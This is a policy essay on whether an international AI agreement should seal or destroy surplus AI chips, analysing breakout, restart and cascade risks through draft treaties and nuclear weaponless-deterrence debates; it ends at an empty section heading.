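# Repeated breakout and restart under an AI chip agreement, with chips stored or destroyed

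## What breakout, restart and cascade mean for AI chips

An international agreement to halt advanced AI development would leave its parties with many computer chips they could no longer use as planned. The parties could lock those chips away under inspection or destroy them, and the choice matters most if the agreement later fails.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have stopped all large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. Each has switched off its surplus chips and let the other's inspectors seal the halls that house them. In the third year, B's inspectors arrive at a site in A and find broken seals and running machines. A needs perhaps three months to finish a forbidden run. B's government has some weeks to decide whether to press A to stop, sabotage the run, or unseal its own chips and start a run too. If both states had destroyed their surplus chips at the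 start, A would have had no sealed chips to restart, but B would have had none to respond with, and A would have known that.

The agreement may also fail more than once. A and B may settle their dispute, sign again, and face the same decision five years later. Or a third state, C, may see B running its chips and unseal its own. People disagree about whether storing chips or destroying them makes repeated failure more likely, and the disagreement depends on a few terms that are easy to confuse.

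### Chips, FLOP and H100-equivalents

An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the work of training or running an AI model. The main examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load.

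One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A training run's size is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the unit at 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database compares chips on 8-bit arithmetic instead, so a Google TPUv7, which has about 2.3 times the H100's speed on that measure, counts as about 2.3 units. The two methods usually give similar ratios between chips. Both use chips' specifications, and real performance can fall short of them.

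Large training runs need thousands of chips because a small group would take too long. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the level above which their draft would prohibit training. At the same rate per chip, 1,600 chips would need about a week. A run a hundred times larger would take 16 chips two centuries and 16,000 chips ten weeks. These figures are optimistic because work never divides perfectly among chips. According to Epoch AI, frontier projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

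The existing stock of AI chips is large compared with what one run needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Five leading developers each used between 0.6 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). One million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A state that wanted to break an agreement would therefore need to unseal only some of its chips. The stock is also unevenly distributed between states. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

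### Three things to do with surplus chips

The mildest option is to keep surplus chips in permitted use, such as running older models or doing scientific work, while inspectors check what they compute. These chips are already in data centers with power, cooling, networks and staff, so a government that wanted to misuse them would have to do little more than expel the inspectors and load different software.

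A sealed stock consists of working AI chips kept powered off in declared storage, under seals and inspection. How quickly they could return to service depends on where they are stored. If inspectors have sealed the racks in a complete data centre, the owner needs only to restore power and test the machines. Chips in a warehouse first need a data centre to house them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites about four months as the fastest completion so far of a frontier data centre, and 12 months as the fastest planned schedule for one that draws a gigawatt. Restarting a sealed stock could therefore take anywhere from a short time to a year, and an agreement that did not specify the place of storage would leave the restart time, the most important number, undetermined.

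Verified destruction means making chips permanently unusable in front of inspectors, who certify it. Without that certification, a state could report chips as scrapped and hide them. Under the MIRI draft, broken and surplus chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

An agreement could mix these approaches. Notes to an earlier version of that draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe declared facilities where inspectors would monitor some chips in use and confirm that others were powered off. The notes treat destruction mainly as something other parties might do to a persistent violator's chips. A mixture makes it harder to compare sealing with destruction, because if A crushes its surplus but keeps a million chips in permitted use, diverting those chips is still its quickest route to a forbidden run.

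### From breakout to rebuilt agreement

A breakout is a party's open or secret move to do what the agreement forbids, fast enough to finish before others can stop it. A's broken seals are one example, but a breakout need not involve seals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides securing compliance into three tasks: preventing parties from acquiring capacity outside the control regime, detecting capacity already outside it, and preventing capacity inside it from escaping. Any of these can fail, since a state might build new chips in secret, use chips it never declared, or seize declared ones. Undeclared chips are a real danger. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Crushing a sealed stock prevents a state from seizing it but does not help inspectors find hidden chips.

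An open breakout can start lawfully. Finke recommends that an agreement allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, a period chosen to let members stay ahead of an outsider building a data centre. If A gave notice and spent the four months preparing its halls, it would break no rule during that time, and B would face much the same decision as before.

To restart is to bring stored, idle or rebuilt capability back into forbidden use. B restarts, for example, when it responds to A by powering up its own sealed chips. "Restart" is a broader term than "breakout" because B may do this openly and with no hope of getting ahead of anyone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the decision as a game between two countries that have paused development. A government that discovers a breach in time restarts if recovering its strategic position is worth the extra cost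 and risk. Restarting is worth it in the model, but that result follows from payoffs that Gan assumes.

In a cascade, one party's breakout leads others to restart, and their restarts lead still others to do the same. Suppose C has no quarrel with A but fears B. C keeps its seals intact when A breaks out, but breaks them a month later because B has restarted. Since C is responding to B, a promise from A to stop might no longer be enough to bring C back.

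An agreement collapses when its main parties no longer observe its limits. A breakout can happen without a collapse. If A backs down after two weeks, lets the inspectors in and reseals its halls while B's chips stay off, the agreement has survived. If A and B both continue their runs, it has collapsed, even if their diplomats say otherwise.

A rebuilt agreement is a new or restored agreement among the same main parties after a collapse. A and B might sign one two years after the collapse because they were frightened by what their runs produced. Each would now know how quickly the other had unsealed its chips, which it didn't know when they signed the first agreement.

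### Window and lead

The window is the time from the start of a breakout to the completion of the forbidden training run. The lead is the time between the first party finishing its run and the second party finishing its own. Suppose A breaks its seals on 1 March and finishes its run on 1 June, a window of three months. B learns of the breakout on 1 April, unseals its own chips and finishes on 15 July, so A's lead is about six weeks.

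The two intervals matter for different reasons. During the window, outsiders can still reverse the breakout by threat, sanction, bargain or sabotage, because the new model does not yet exist. They never have the whole window, because they don't learn of the breakout immediately. B, for example, did not know about it in March. Once A has finished the run, outsiders can no longer stop it, and the lead matters because it is the time A has the stronger system to itself. Whether a six-week lead is worth the risk depends on what A could do with it. In one case, Gan supposes that a leading country's breakout becomes decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, but that figure is assumed rather than estimated.

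A change in who holds chips can lengthen one of the two intervals, the window or the lead, without changing the other. If A still has its sealed chips but B has destroyed its own, the window is still three months because A works just as fast, but the lead grows by the time B needs to obtain new chips. If both have destroyed their chips, the window grows because A must first make or buy new ones, and the lead depends on how much sooner A gets them than B. Skill also affects the lead. Finke puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and equal stocks of sealed chips might not erase that kind of advantage.

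Gan uses "response window" for a related but different quantity, the time a lagging rival would need to catch up with the frozen frontier in secret minus the delay before the other side's response takes effect. The paper's example shows how this margin can shrink while everyone complies. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch the halted leader. After two years it needs only 5.74 months, even though the capability gap is the same, because the model assumes that computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. That rate is an assumption, but the same mechanism would operate under any agreement that sealed today's chips and let factories keep making more.

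### How an agreement fails more than once

Repeated failure can happen over time among the same parties. An agreement collapses, its members rebuild it, and one of them breaks it again. The important facts are then what each party holds at the second signing: chips that have already been through one breakout, and factories built and models trained since the first agreement collapsed. The parties also decide again whether to seal or destroy their chips, this time having seen one agreement fail.

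On the other path, one party's breakout leads others to break out in a cascade, which may take only months. The cascade depends on how many states hold usable chips, how soon each can power them up, and whom each fears. The two paths can combine, because a cascade may cause the collapse after which the parties rebuild.

Advocates of destroying the chips claim that it would slow both the first breakout and the restarts that might follow. A party with no stored chips would have to manufacture them before it could break out, which would give others more time to respond. States that might follow it would face the same delay, so the cascade would have time to stop before the next state restarted. If the agreement collapsed and a new one was reached, destroying the chips again would delay the next attempt by the same amount.

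The opposing claim is that stored chips prevent the first breakout if all parties hold them. If A knows that B and C can unseal their chips within days of an alarm, it can expect too short a lead to justify breaking its own seals. Without a first breakout, there is nothing to spread to other states and no collapse to recover from. On this view, destroying the chips removes the means of responding to a state that cheats, and gives an advantage to whichever state secretly kept some chips or can rebuild fastest.

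Destroying finished chips also leaves intact the means of making more. *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists these as design software and reusable circuit designs, manufacturing equipment and materials, explicit knowledge such as intellectual property, and people with the know-how to run a factory. With the factories still running, replacements could come quickly. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, more than any leading developer was using at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimates. Scher and colleagues suggest that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, but only if the world had decommissioned the chip supply chain along with the chips.

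States would also recover at different speeds. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, as Epoch AI explains. China's Huawei builds its chips through a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025. If A and B destroyed equal stocks, the one with better access to factories could break out again first.

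Trained models survive as well. A model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy, and running it takes far less hardware than training it. Scher and colleagues note that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published many of them for anyone to download. The models from the last breakout are a bigger problem for a rebuilt agreement. If one of them were dangerous merely to run, limits on training would no longer be enough, and if it could do AI research, it might find ways to train its successor on fewer chips.

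## A draft agreement that keeps AI chips in monitored facilities

Scher and colleagues wrote a full draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary on each. It would halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until the world knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and keep records. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips but chose to keep most of them in use under monitoring.

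### The rules on chips

Article V covers any cluster of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as a cluster if they share a site or a fast network. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must find every cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and give the Technical Body a register of chip locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. The party must update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters may have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

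The 120-day deadline looks optimistic beside the expected timetable in the paper's appendix. Authorities would be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but clusters between 16 and 100 would take up to two years. Most chips sit in relatively few large facilities, so the early counts would still cover most of the world's capacity.

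Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would check that chips do only permitted work, such as running older models. Connecting the chips with low-bandwidth cables would help, because training by 2025 methods requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If the Technical Body cannot verify what some chips are doing, Article VII obliges the owner to power them off, and inspectors keep confirming that they stay off. This is the only way the draft would create a sealed stock of chips, and it depends on how good the monitoring is. Chips that nobody needs can keep running if inspectors can verify their work. The authors expect the power-off rule to matter early on, since they think chip owners could bypass today's remote monitoring.

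Owners may also destroy surplus or broken chips, but they must use an approved method under oversight and cannot salvage or resell parts without permission. A chip stays on the count until its destruction is certified. The approved methods are left to an annex that has not been written. The paper also suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. No article requires a party to destroy anything while it stays in the agreement and complies with it.

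Chip production would continue under the agreement. Article VI places the factories under monitoring and allows the Council to cap annual production, so that parties can replace ageing chips and expand modestly without building up the means for a rapid breakout. The authors estimate that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, so an agreement that lasted for decades would outlive nearly all the chips it began with, and the stock available for a breakout would depend on how many chips the Council had let the factories make. The cap therefore becomes more important over time, but it is optional and needs both American and Chinese consent.

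### Why the authors keep the chips

The main objection to keeping the chips, which the paper itself raises, is that a country that decided to flout the agreement might finish before others could stop it. If it first had to rebuild chips and factories, it might need a decade or more, and building up chip production is conspicuous, which would help others notice and intervene. The paper still concludes that the longer delay is not clearly worth shutting off every AI chip.

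That loss includes the useful work that chips do when they run existing models. This is a good reason to keep chips that are running, but a weaker reason to keep chips that inspectors have had switched off, which are valuable only for future use. According to the paper, which relies on a 2024 estimate, secure monitoring mechanisms built into chips will probably need another two to five years of development, though cruder versions might be ready in months. Fitting them to existing chips could take another one or two years. By then, many sealed chips would be near the end of their useful lives.

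Destroying only the surplus chips would therefore cost much less than destroying all of them, the alternative considered in the paper. It would also achieve less, since a party could still divert the chips it had kept running.

Letting countries keep their chips also makes the agreement easier to join. Only parties may own AI chips and the plants that make them, which the paper describes as an incentive for states outside the agreement. That incentive is stronger for countries that hope to import chips than for the United States and China, which already have chips and factories. Those two would still lose less by signing than they would under a treaty that required destruction. No agreement can work without them, so the smaller loss may decide whether there is one. The paper says the draft was meant to balance effectiveness against political viability.

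Their argument depends mostly on the claim that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would stop "rogue states" even if the chips still exist. They acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. The outcome of an open breakout would depend on how other countries respond. The United States and China could put enormous pressure on a small state if they acted together. But these two countries hold most of the chips, and the claim about rogue states does not cover a breakout by either one.

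According to the paper, the benefit of destroying chips also depends on training methods no longer improving. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. If the draft's ban on research into training methods failed and that rate continued for five years, a forbidden run would need about 1/243 of the computation, and a state could attempt it with a small number of hidden or newly made chips. That would shorten the decade of delay. It would also shorten a breakout with stored chips, so it is not a reason to store chips rather than destroy them.

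Scher and colleagues argue that chips gathered in known places are easier to watch and disable, and that a party that expects to lose its chips has less reason to misuse them. They never argue that stored chips deter a breakout because rivals could restart their own, and no article of the draft agreement allows an injured party to begin a forbidden run in response. They do remark that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of someone else's covert project against the danger of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

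### Enforcement and withdrawal

A party that suspects another of a violation starts with a complaint. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Council can then call a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber operations, seizure of chips, and military action to disable or destroy hardware. They are a last resort except in emergencies.

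These deadlines are meant to be fast, but a large cluster of chips could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit sooner. The paper's appendix shows 100,000 H100s reaching it in under three hours, although a run worth breaking the agreement for would probably be far larger and take much longer.

A bigger difficulty is that the Council needs consensus, so if the United States or China is accused, it can veto the challenge inspection and the finding of a violation. The other country would have to fall back on Article XII, which lets any party take Protective Actions by itself on credible evidence. All parties promise not to retaliate against such actions, but the country taking them would be attacking facilities in a nuclear-armed state and trusting that state to keep this promise while violating another part of the agreement.

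The earlier text, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids this problem. Its council consists of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected states. The council approves inspections and makes most other decisions by majority, so no single state can block them. But the draft has no cap on chip production.

The notes in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies refer to making it easier to "destroy" a persistent violator's chips, while the same sentence in the November 2025 draft has "disable". The later draft also adds a way for the Council to switch chips off remotely to the possible monitoring tools. Article XII in both texts permits military action to destroy AI hardware, so the new wording doesn't remove that power. The change could still matter after the agreement collapses, since an owner may be able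 to repair disabled chips and use them again.

Either text would let a party leave lawfully if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The party must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, either move its covered chips and chipmaking equipment abroad into custody that the Council approves or make them permanently inoperable. Others may still take Protective Actions against it after it leaves. Scher and colleagues say these terms go further than any they readily found in past treaties. They justify the terms partly by the risk that if one country leaves to race for superintelligence, others will follow.

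This would work on a state that wants to leave for some other reason and has no plans to train, but a state that wants to leave in order to train would gain nothing by giving notice. It would do better to expel the inspectors and start training. The paper acknowledges this problem and notes that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

The paper also lists stronger measures that were left out to keep the draft minimal. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters. Chips could have locks that stop them working unless several parties keep renewing a licence. Parties could also place important infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. The mutual switches would allow chips to keep doing permitted work while a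 rival remained able to disable them permanently. But a state could also use the switches to disable its rival's chips at the start of its own breakout.

### What a first collapse would leave

Suppose A and B, the two rival states from the earlier example, have followed the draft for three years. A then expels the inspectors and starts a forbidden run. B fails to stop the run and starts its own, and the agreement collapses.

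Both states still hold nearly all the chips they held the day before. The draft leaves chips on their owners' territory, many of them in the data centres where they were already working, so neither state has to build anything before it restarts. Smaller parties also still have their chips, unless someone has seized or bombed them. Only a state that left lawfully and surrendered its chips when it left is sure to have none, which puts states that follow the rules at a disadvantage.

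If A and B are the United States and China, each also knows a good deal about the other's chips. The latest register is about three months old at most, and the Technical Body must pass everything it learns to both countries without filtering it. Each can therefore estimate how much capacity the other can bring to its run and where to aim an attack. This knowledge starts to go out of date when the inspectors leave, because A can move its chips. A certificate that chips were destroyed in the first year is still accurate in the fourth.

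Neither register would have been complete. Groups of chips below the 16-unit limit do not have to be declared, and a state may have hidden larger groups from the start. The authors think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that clusters below 100 could be quite difficult to find.

If A and B later negotiate a rebuilt agreement, they would have the old registers, production records, and experience of which monitoring methods had worked. Inspectors could compare serial numbers and ask what had happened to any missing chips. A and B would also have to deal with the models from the two runs. The draft treats a model made before the agreement takes effect as an existing model, which parties may run and may train further with up to 10^23 FLOP, subject to inspectors' approval above 10^22.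 If A and B signed the same text again, models trained during the collapse would count as existing models too, an odd result, because they would predate the second signing.

The draft's Article I would still forbid anyone from deploying a superintelligence. If a less capable model were dangerous just to run, the authors say, governments would need more invasive controls than the draft contains.

The draft does not specify how a party that has broken out could return, whether it would first have to surrender chips, or whether the limits should be tighter the second time. The closest provision, in Article XII, requires Protective Actions to end once the violator has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips. That might provide settlement terms for a breakout that others halt in time, but it would be of little use after a collapse in which several states have restarted and none is in a position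 to demand surrender.

The commentary suggests a reason for the silence. It says a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once" because it would probably kill everyone. If that is right, the first such breakout would probably leave nobody to sign a second agreement. But a forbidden training run might also stop halfway, or produce a model that is stronger than its predecessors but not decisive. The parties would survive either outcome and could face another breakout.

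### Finke's shorter agreement

Finke starts from a similar limit on training but expects enforcement to achieve less. Finke assumes that the NATO states and China have signed, that none of them can shut down another's AI development, and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations. The agreement would run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

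The four-month notice period matches the fastest data-centre build so far. If an outsider that had been far behind obtained enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit, a member that gave notice when the outsider began building would be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. Under the 12-month notice period in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the member would have to wait eight months longer and would also have lost its chips.

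Four months is a short notice period for a treaty. Finke places it at the 28th percentile in a set of 86 international agreements, and warns that construction times could fall. Finke recommends a right to withdraw only on the assumption that a capable outsider exists. Without one, Finke would leave the right out, partly because states have quarrelled over withdrawals from earlier arms treaties.

The reasoning from construction times applies to an outsider that has chips but no building to put them in. A member that has kept its chips in working data centres could start training on the day its notice ran out. Four months' warning might be enough for other members if their own chips were also in place. If they had destroyed their chips, the notice period would have to give them time to obtain new ones. Finke does not discuss whether to store or destroy chips, but the parties cannot set a sensible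 notice period until they have decided.

The choice also depends on how long the agreement lasts. A government that expects the limits to rise after five years has good reason to keep its chips and factories ready. Finke notes that developers who were confident a fixed-term agreement would lapse could spend the time before expiry preparing for a bigger effort. If every party still had its chips, they could all restart the day the agreement expired without breaking a rule. An agreement of unlimited duration has no such date, and the chips a party gives up at the start would have become obsolete anyway while the agreement was still in force.

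### The position of governments

Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. In mid-2026 Finke still described efforts toward an international agreement as at a very early stage. Scher and colleagues point to a 2024 understanding between the United States and China as something to build on, but it restricts AI control over nuclear weapons and does not cover AI chips. American export controls limit which countries can buy AI chips and the machines that make them, but they are one government's rules and do not require buyers to seal or destroy the chips they already have.

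Under the proposal, the United States and China would move towards the full agreement in stages. They would begin with joint declarations, some sharing of information and limited tracking of chips. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials, give advance notice of large training runs, and confidentially disclose each year where their data centres are and how much capacity they have. Only at the third stage would they start negotiating over gathering chips into monitored facilities and banning large training runs. Until then, each government would keep all its chips in service while learning more about what the other holds.

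## Whether stocks held by every party deter a breakout

The draft by Scher and colleagues does not rely on rivals' ability to restart their chips. The argument that this ability would deter a breakout comes mainly from writing on nuclear weapons. Since 1946, strategists have disagreed over whether states that had given up their bombs could deter one another simply by being able to build more. Ford (2010) gathered the arguments on both sides in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*. Ford, a former American non-proliferation envoy, had told a disarmament conference in 2007, on his government's behalf, that the idea deserved study.

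### From shared plants to virtual arsenals

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) advised the State Department on how an international body might control the technology. Their text, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own every dangerous plant in the world, including those that made bomb material. But each plant had to be in some country, and they saw that no international guard could hold one against the host's army.

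The plan was to make seizure pointless by spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among several nations. If one state seized the ones on its soil, the others could take over the ones on theirs, so that "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage."

The scheme also relied on a long delay between seizing a stockpile and having enough weapons to matter. The consultants wanted stockpiles to be small and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for bombs. They estimated that a state would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war. Everyone else would see the seizure at once and have most of that year to respond. Chips sealed in complete data centres would give rivals the same equality but much less time to respond, while chips sealed in warehouses would come closer to the 1946 design.

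An equal distribution of plants would have taken years to build. The American plants would have stayed in place while the Authority set up others elsewhere, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down early. This is unlikely to have reassured the Soviet government. AI chips start from a similar imbalance. The United States has about seven times as much recent capacity as China, and the ratio would remain if each sealed the same share. The 1946 plan failed at the United Nations, so nobody found out whether equal plants would have deterred a seizure.

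The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn took up part of the idea in 1960. He was interested in the mobilization base, meaning the factories, designs and trained people that let a state arm quickly. According to Ford, Kahn thought a strong American base would make cheating on an arms treaty unprofitable, because Soviet leaders would expect an accelerated arms race in return. Kahn was considering treaties that let both sides keep many weapons.

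Jonathan Schell, a campaigner for disarmament, extended the argument to a world without nuclear weapons. In *The Abolition* (1984) he reasoned that nobody could erase the knowledge of how to make a bomb, so a state that rearmed would soon face rearmed opponents. He called this "weaponless deterrence", in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." His proposed treaty would let states prepare to make weapons and hold each state to a defined level of readiness. Schell also required that the capacity to rearm survive a first strike, and said states should have defences good enough to blunt the small, untested force a cheat could secretly assemble.

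Michael Mazarr's 1997 volume on "virtual nuclear arsenals" proposed that states take their weapons apart, for example by removing warheads from missiles, and keep the pieces. They could then put a few dozen weapons back together within days or weeks.

The stored weapon parts Mazarr describes are the closest nuclear counterpart to a sealed stock of chips, while the factories and blueprints Schell describes resemble what would remain after verified destruction. Both expected that the ability to respond would deter a breakout. Destroying chips would therefore weaken this kind of deterrence but not end it between states that can make more chips.

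### Hair triggers, hidden caches and races

The economist Thomas Schelling examined deterrence under total disarmament in a 1962 article and returned to it in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), when abolition was again popular. He compared having the bomb to Switzerland's having an army, in that Switzerland did not really have one but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He argued that what a government really has is a schedule of how many weapons it could produce by what date, and that no treaty can reduce that schedule to nothing.

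He then asked what would happen if a major war broke out or looked likely. Every responsible government would have to assume that others were about to rearm, so it would rearm too. The first to finish rearming might, in what it considered self-defence, bomb its rival's weapons plants or threaten to bomb them unless the rival stopped work and admitted inspectors. Several countries would therefore keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of each other's plants to attack. This could happen even if no country had wanted a breakout. Similarly, A and B could unseal their chips during a quarrel over shipping or territory, each expecting the other to do so.

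Schelling saw one possible way out, in which the parties would hurriedly agree to rearm together, each up to a small arsenal, with the disarmament inspectors watching. This remedy would work less well for AI. Bombs can deter without being used, but two matched and inspected training runs would produce the systems that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

Kahn praised mobilization bases but thought a completely disarmed world would be "hopelessly unstable". Each state would assume that others had hidden a few weapons and would hide some of its own as a precaution. If the treaty then failed, the state that was ahead might decide to end the arms race by attacking its opponent. Kahn proposed that both sides keep enough weapons that a few hidden ones would make little difference.

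One of the better arguments for storing chips is that stored stocks make a hidden cache less of an advantage. Suppose state A has hidden 200,000 H100-equivalents. If A and state B each also have four million in sealed storage, the cache adds only 5% to what A could run. If both have destroyed all the chips they declared, only A can train. The difference between storing and destroying chips is smaller when both states keep many chips in permitted use, because B could divert some of those.

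The political scientist Kenneth Waltz doubted that factories could deter an attack. He argued that only weapons deter, and that the prospect of weapons is "deterrence one step removed." An aggressor might seize territory before its victim had rearmed, then dare the victim to start a nuclear war to get it back. Waltz also expected governments to worry constantly that others could rearm faster. Arsenals able to survive a first strike had removed the temptation to move first, and he thought virtual arsenals, meaning the capacity to rearm, would bring it back.

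Mazarr called unequal reaction times perhaps the most serious problem with his own proposal. Ford says the likely result is an arms race in the speed of rearming. States would choose weapons that they could assemble quickly, and might build components in advance. He borrows an example from Kahn. A tank turret cast in one piece is stronger, but only a few foundries can make it, so a country planning to expand production in a crisis would prefer turrets made of several pieces.

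The equivalent for chips would be to leave the racks wired, drill the staff, and keep training code and data ready. Each step would shorten the time a state needs to restart its chips, but would also give its rival a reason to think a breakout was near.

### The replies and Ford's doubts

Mazarr replied that a race to rearm need not end in an attack, because states were "highly unlikely" to adopt plans to launch weapons as they came off the assembly line. Ford finds no basis for this confidence. If the slower state's means of rearming are vulnerable, the faster state has a strong reason to strike while it is ahead, whatever its doctrine.

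Bruce Blair, who had studied nuclear command systems, argued that a race would become more stable as it went on. Governments would raise readiness gradually, and the forces already on alert would act as "ballast" for the rest. Ford calls this an astonishing concession and asks why governments should take forces off alert if alert forces make a crisis safer. The question is fair, but a government might accept a more dangerous return to armament in exchange for many quieter years in which a false alarm could not start a nuclear war. Blair's argument still does not address the start of the race, when one state has a few weapons and the other has none, which is the stage Schelling feared.

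Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, disputed Schelling's belief that a few bombs could decide a war. Following the writer Ward Wilson, he argued that destroying cities does not win wars. Union troops burned Atlanta and took Richmond, but the American Civil War ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat, and a handful of nuclear weapons is poorly suited to defeating armies. He reasoned that powers that had agreed to disarm would already have accepted this and would have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. They would be less tempted to rearm in a crisis and less alarmed if a rival did.

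If Bollfrass is right, a disarmed world is more stable than Schelling thought, but because bombs are not worth much to a cheat, with the ability to rearm adding little. Bollfrass also assumes that states could disarm only after their relations had improved. In a shorter essay, *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?* (2010), Ford notes that some scholars share this assumption, which implies that the conditions for abolition would themselves remove much of the danger. Others answer that weaponless deterrence was attractive because it might work between states that still distrust each other. An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably have to work despite such distrust.

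Ford raises a further difficulty, which he says the literature had hardly touched. A rival's ability to rearm deters a state that wants the bomb only for the advantage of having it when the rival does not. But a weak state that fears a strong neighbour's army may prefer both having nuclear weapons to neither having them. The neighbour's promise to rearm would not deter such a state.

The means of rearming must also survive. A submarine on patrol with an armed missile is hard to destroy. If the warhead is in one depot, the missile in another and the submarine at a pier, an attacker can prevent rearming by hitting any one of them, the port or the route between them. Inspection makes such an attack easier because, as Schelling points out, inspected storage cannot be secret. Mazarr admitted that verification and survival "trade off fairly directly". The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz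 suggested deep tunnels. Ford replies that a state would need to protect a working system, which sealing the pieces in separate caverns would not do.

Even a state whose capacity survives may not use it. Brad Roberts used "wildfire" to describe the danger that preparations to rearm would spread to many states and then lead to weapons. Peter Wilson asked what American president would restart production if that would set off other programmes around the world, unless the threat were extraordinary. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, recalled that Allied inspectors had ignored German violations of the Treaty of Versailles. He thought governments would go to great lengths to avoid noticing a violation if noticing it would force them to rearm. This reluctance to rearm or to notice violations could encourage a would-be violator.

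Finally, the ability to rearm fades. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado stopped making plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, in 1989. Los Alamos National Laboratory delivered its first replacement in 2003, and that design did not pass quality review until 2007. "We could do it after ten years, but it was really hard," one expert told Ford. When engineers prepared to refurbish the W-76 warhead, they found that nobody could make Fogbank, a classified material inside it. The weapons agency had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had left. It took until 2008 to produce the material again. Sealing chips would preserve the hardware but not the skill to use it. After a decade without large training runs, a state might have few engineers who had ever kept 100,000 chips working on a single run.

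### Warheads already in storage

The United States has practised a partial version of this policy since the end of the Cold War, keeping a large reserve of warheads as it reduced its deployed weapons after the START treaty of 1991. In its 1994 review, the Clinton administration called the policy "lead and hedge", meaning that America would lead in reductions but store enough warheads to put back on missiles if relations with Russia soured. Ford, speaking for the government in 2007, said the stored warheads also insured against a technical fault in those still deployed. In its 2010 review, the Obama administration planned to restore the weapons factories and then rely less on stored warheads, which implies that officials regarded factories and finished weapons as partial substitutes.

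Russia keeps remanufacturing its warheads, while the United States maintains the ones it has already built. James Acton, Edward Ifft and John McLaughlin inferred in 2010 that Russia could probably make far more plutonium pits in a year than the United States. Two states with similar stockpiles could therefore rearm at very different speeds after disarming.

New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian strategic forces, capped deployed warheads but not stored ones. Its expiry in February 2026 removed the legal barrier to deploying stored warheads. If either country deployed them, that move and the other's response could help show how states use stored capability when limits lapse. It would still be a weak test of weaponless deterrence, because both countries have large forces ready to fire, and a few hundred extra warheads matter much less to them than the first few would in a disarmed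 world.

### The dispute as a two-party game

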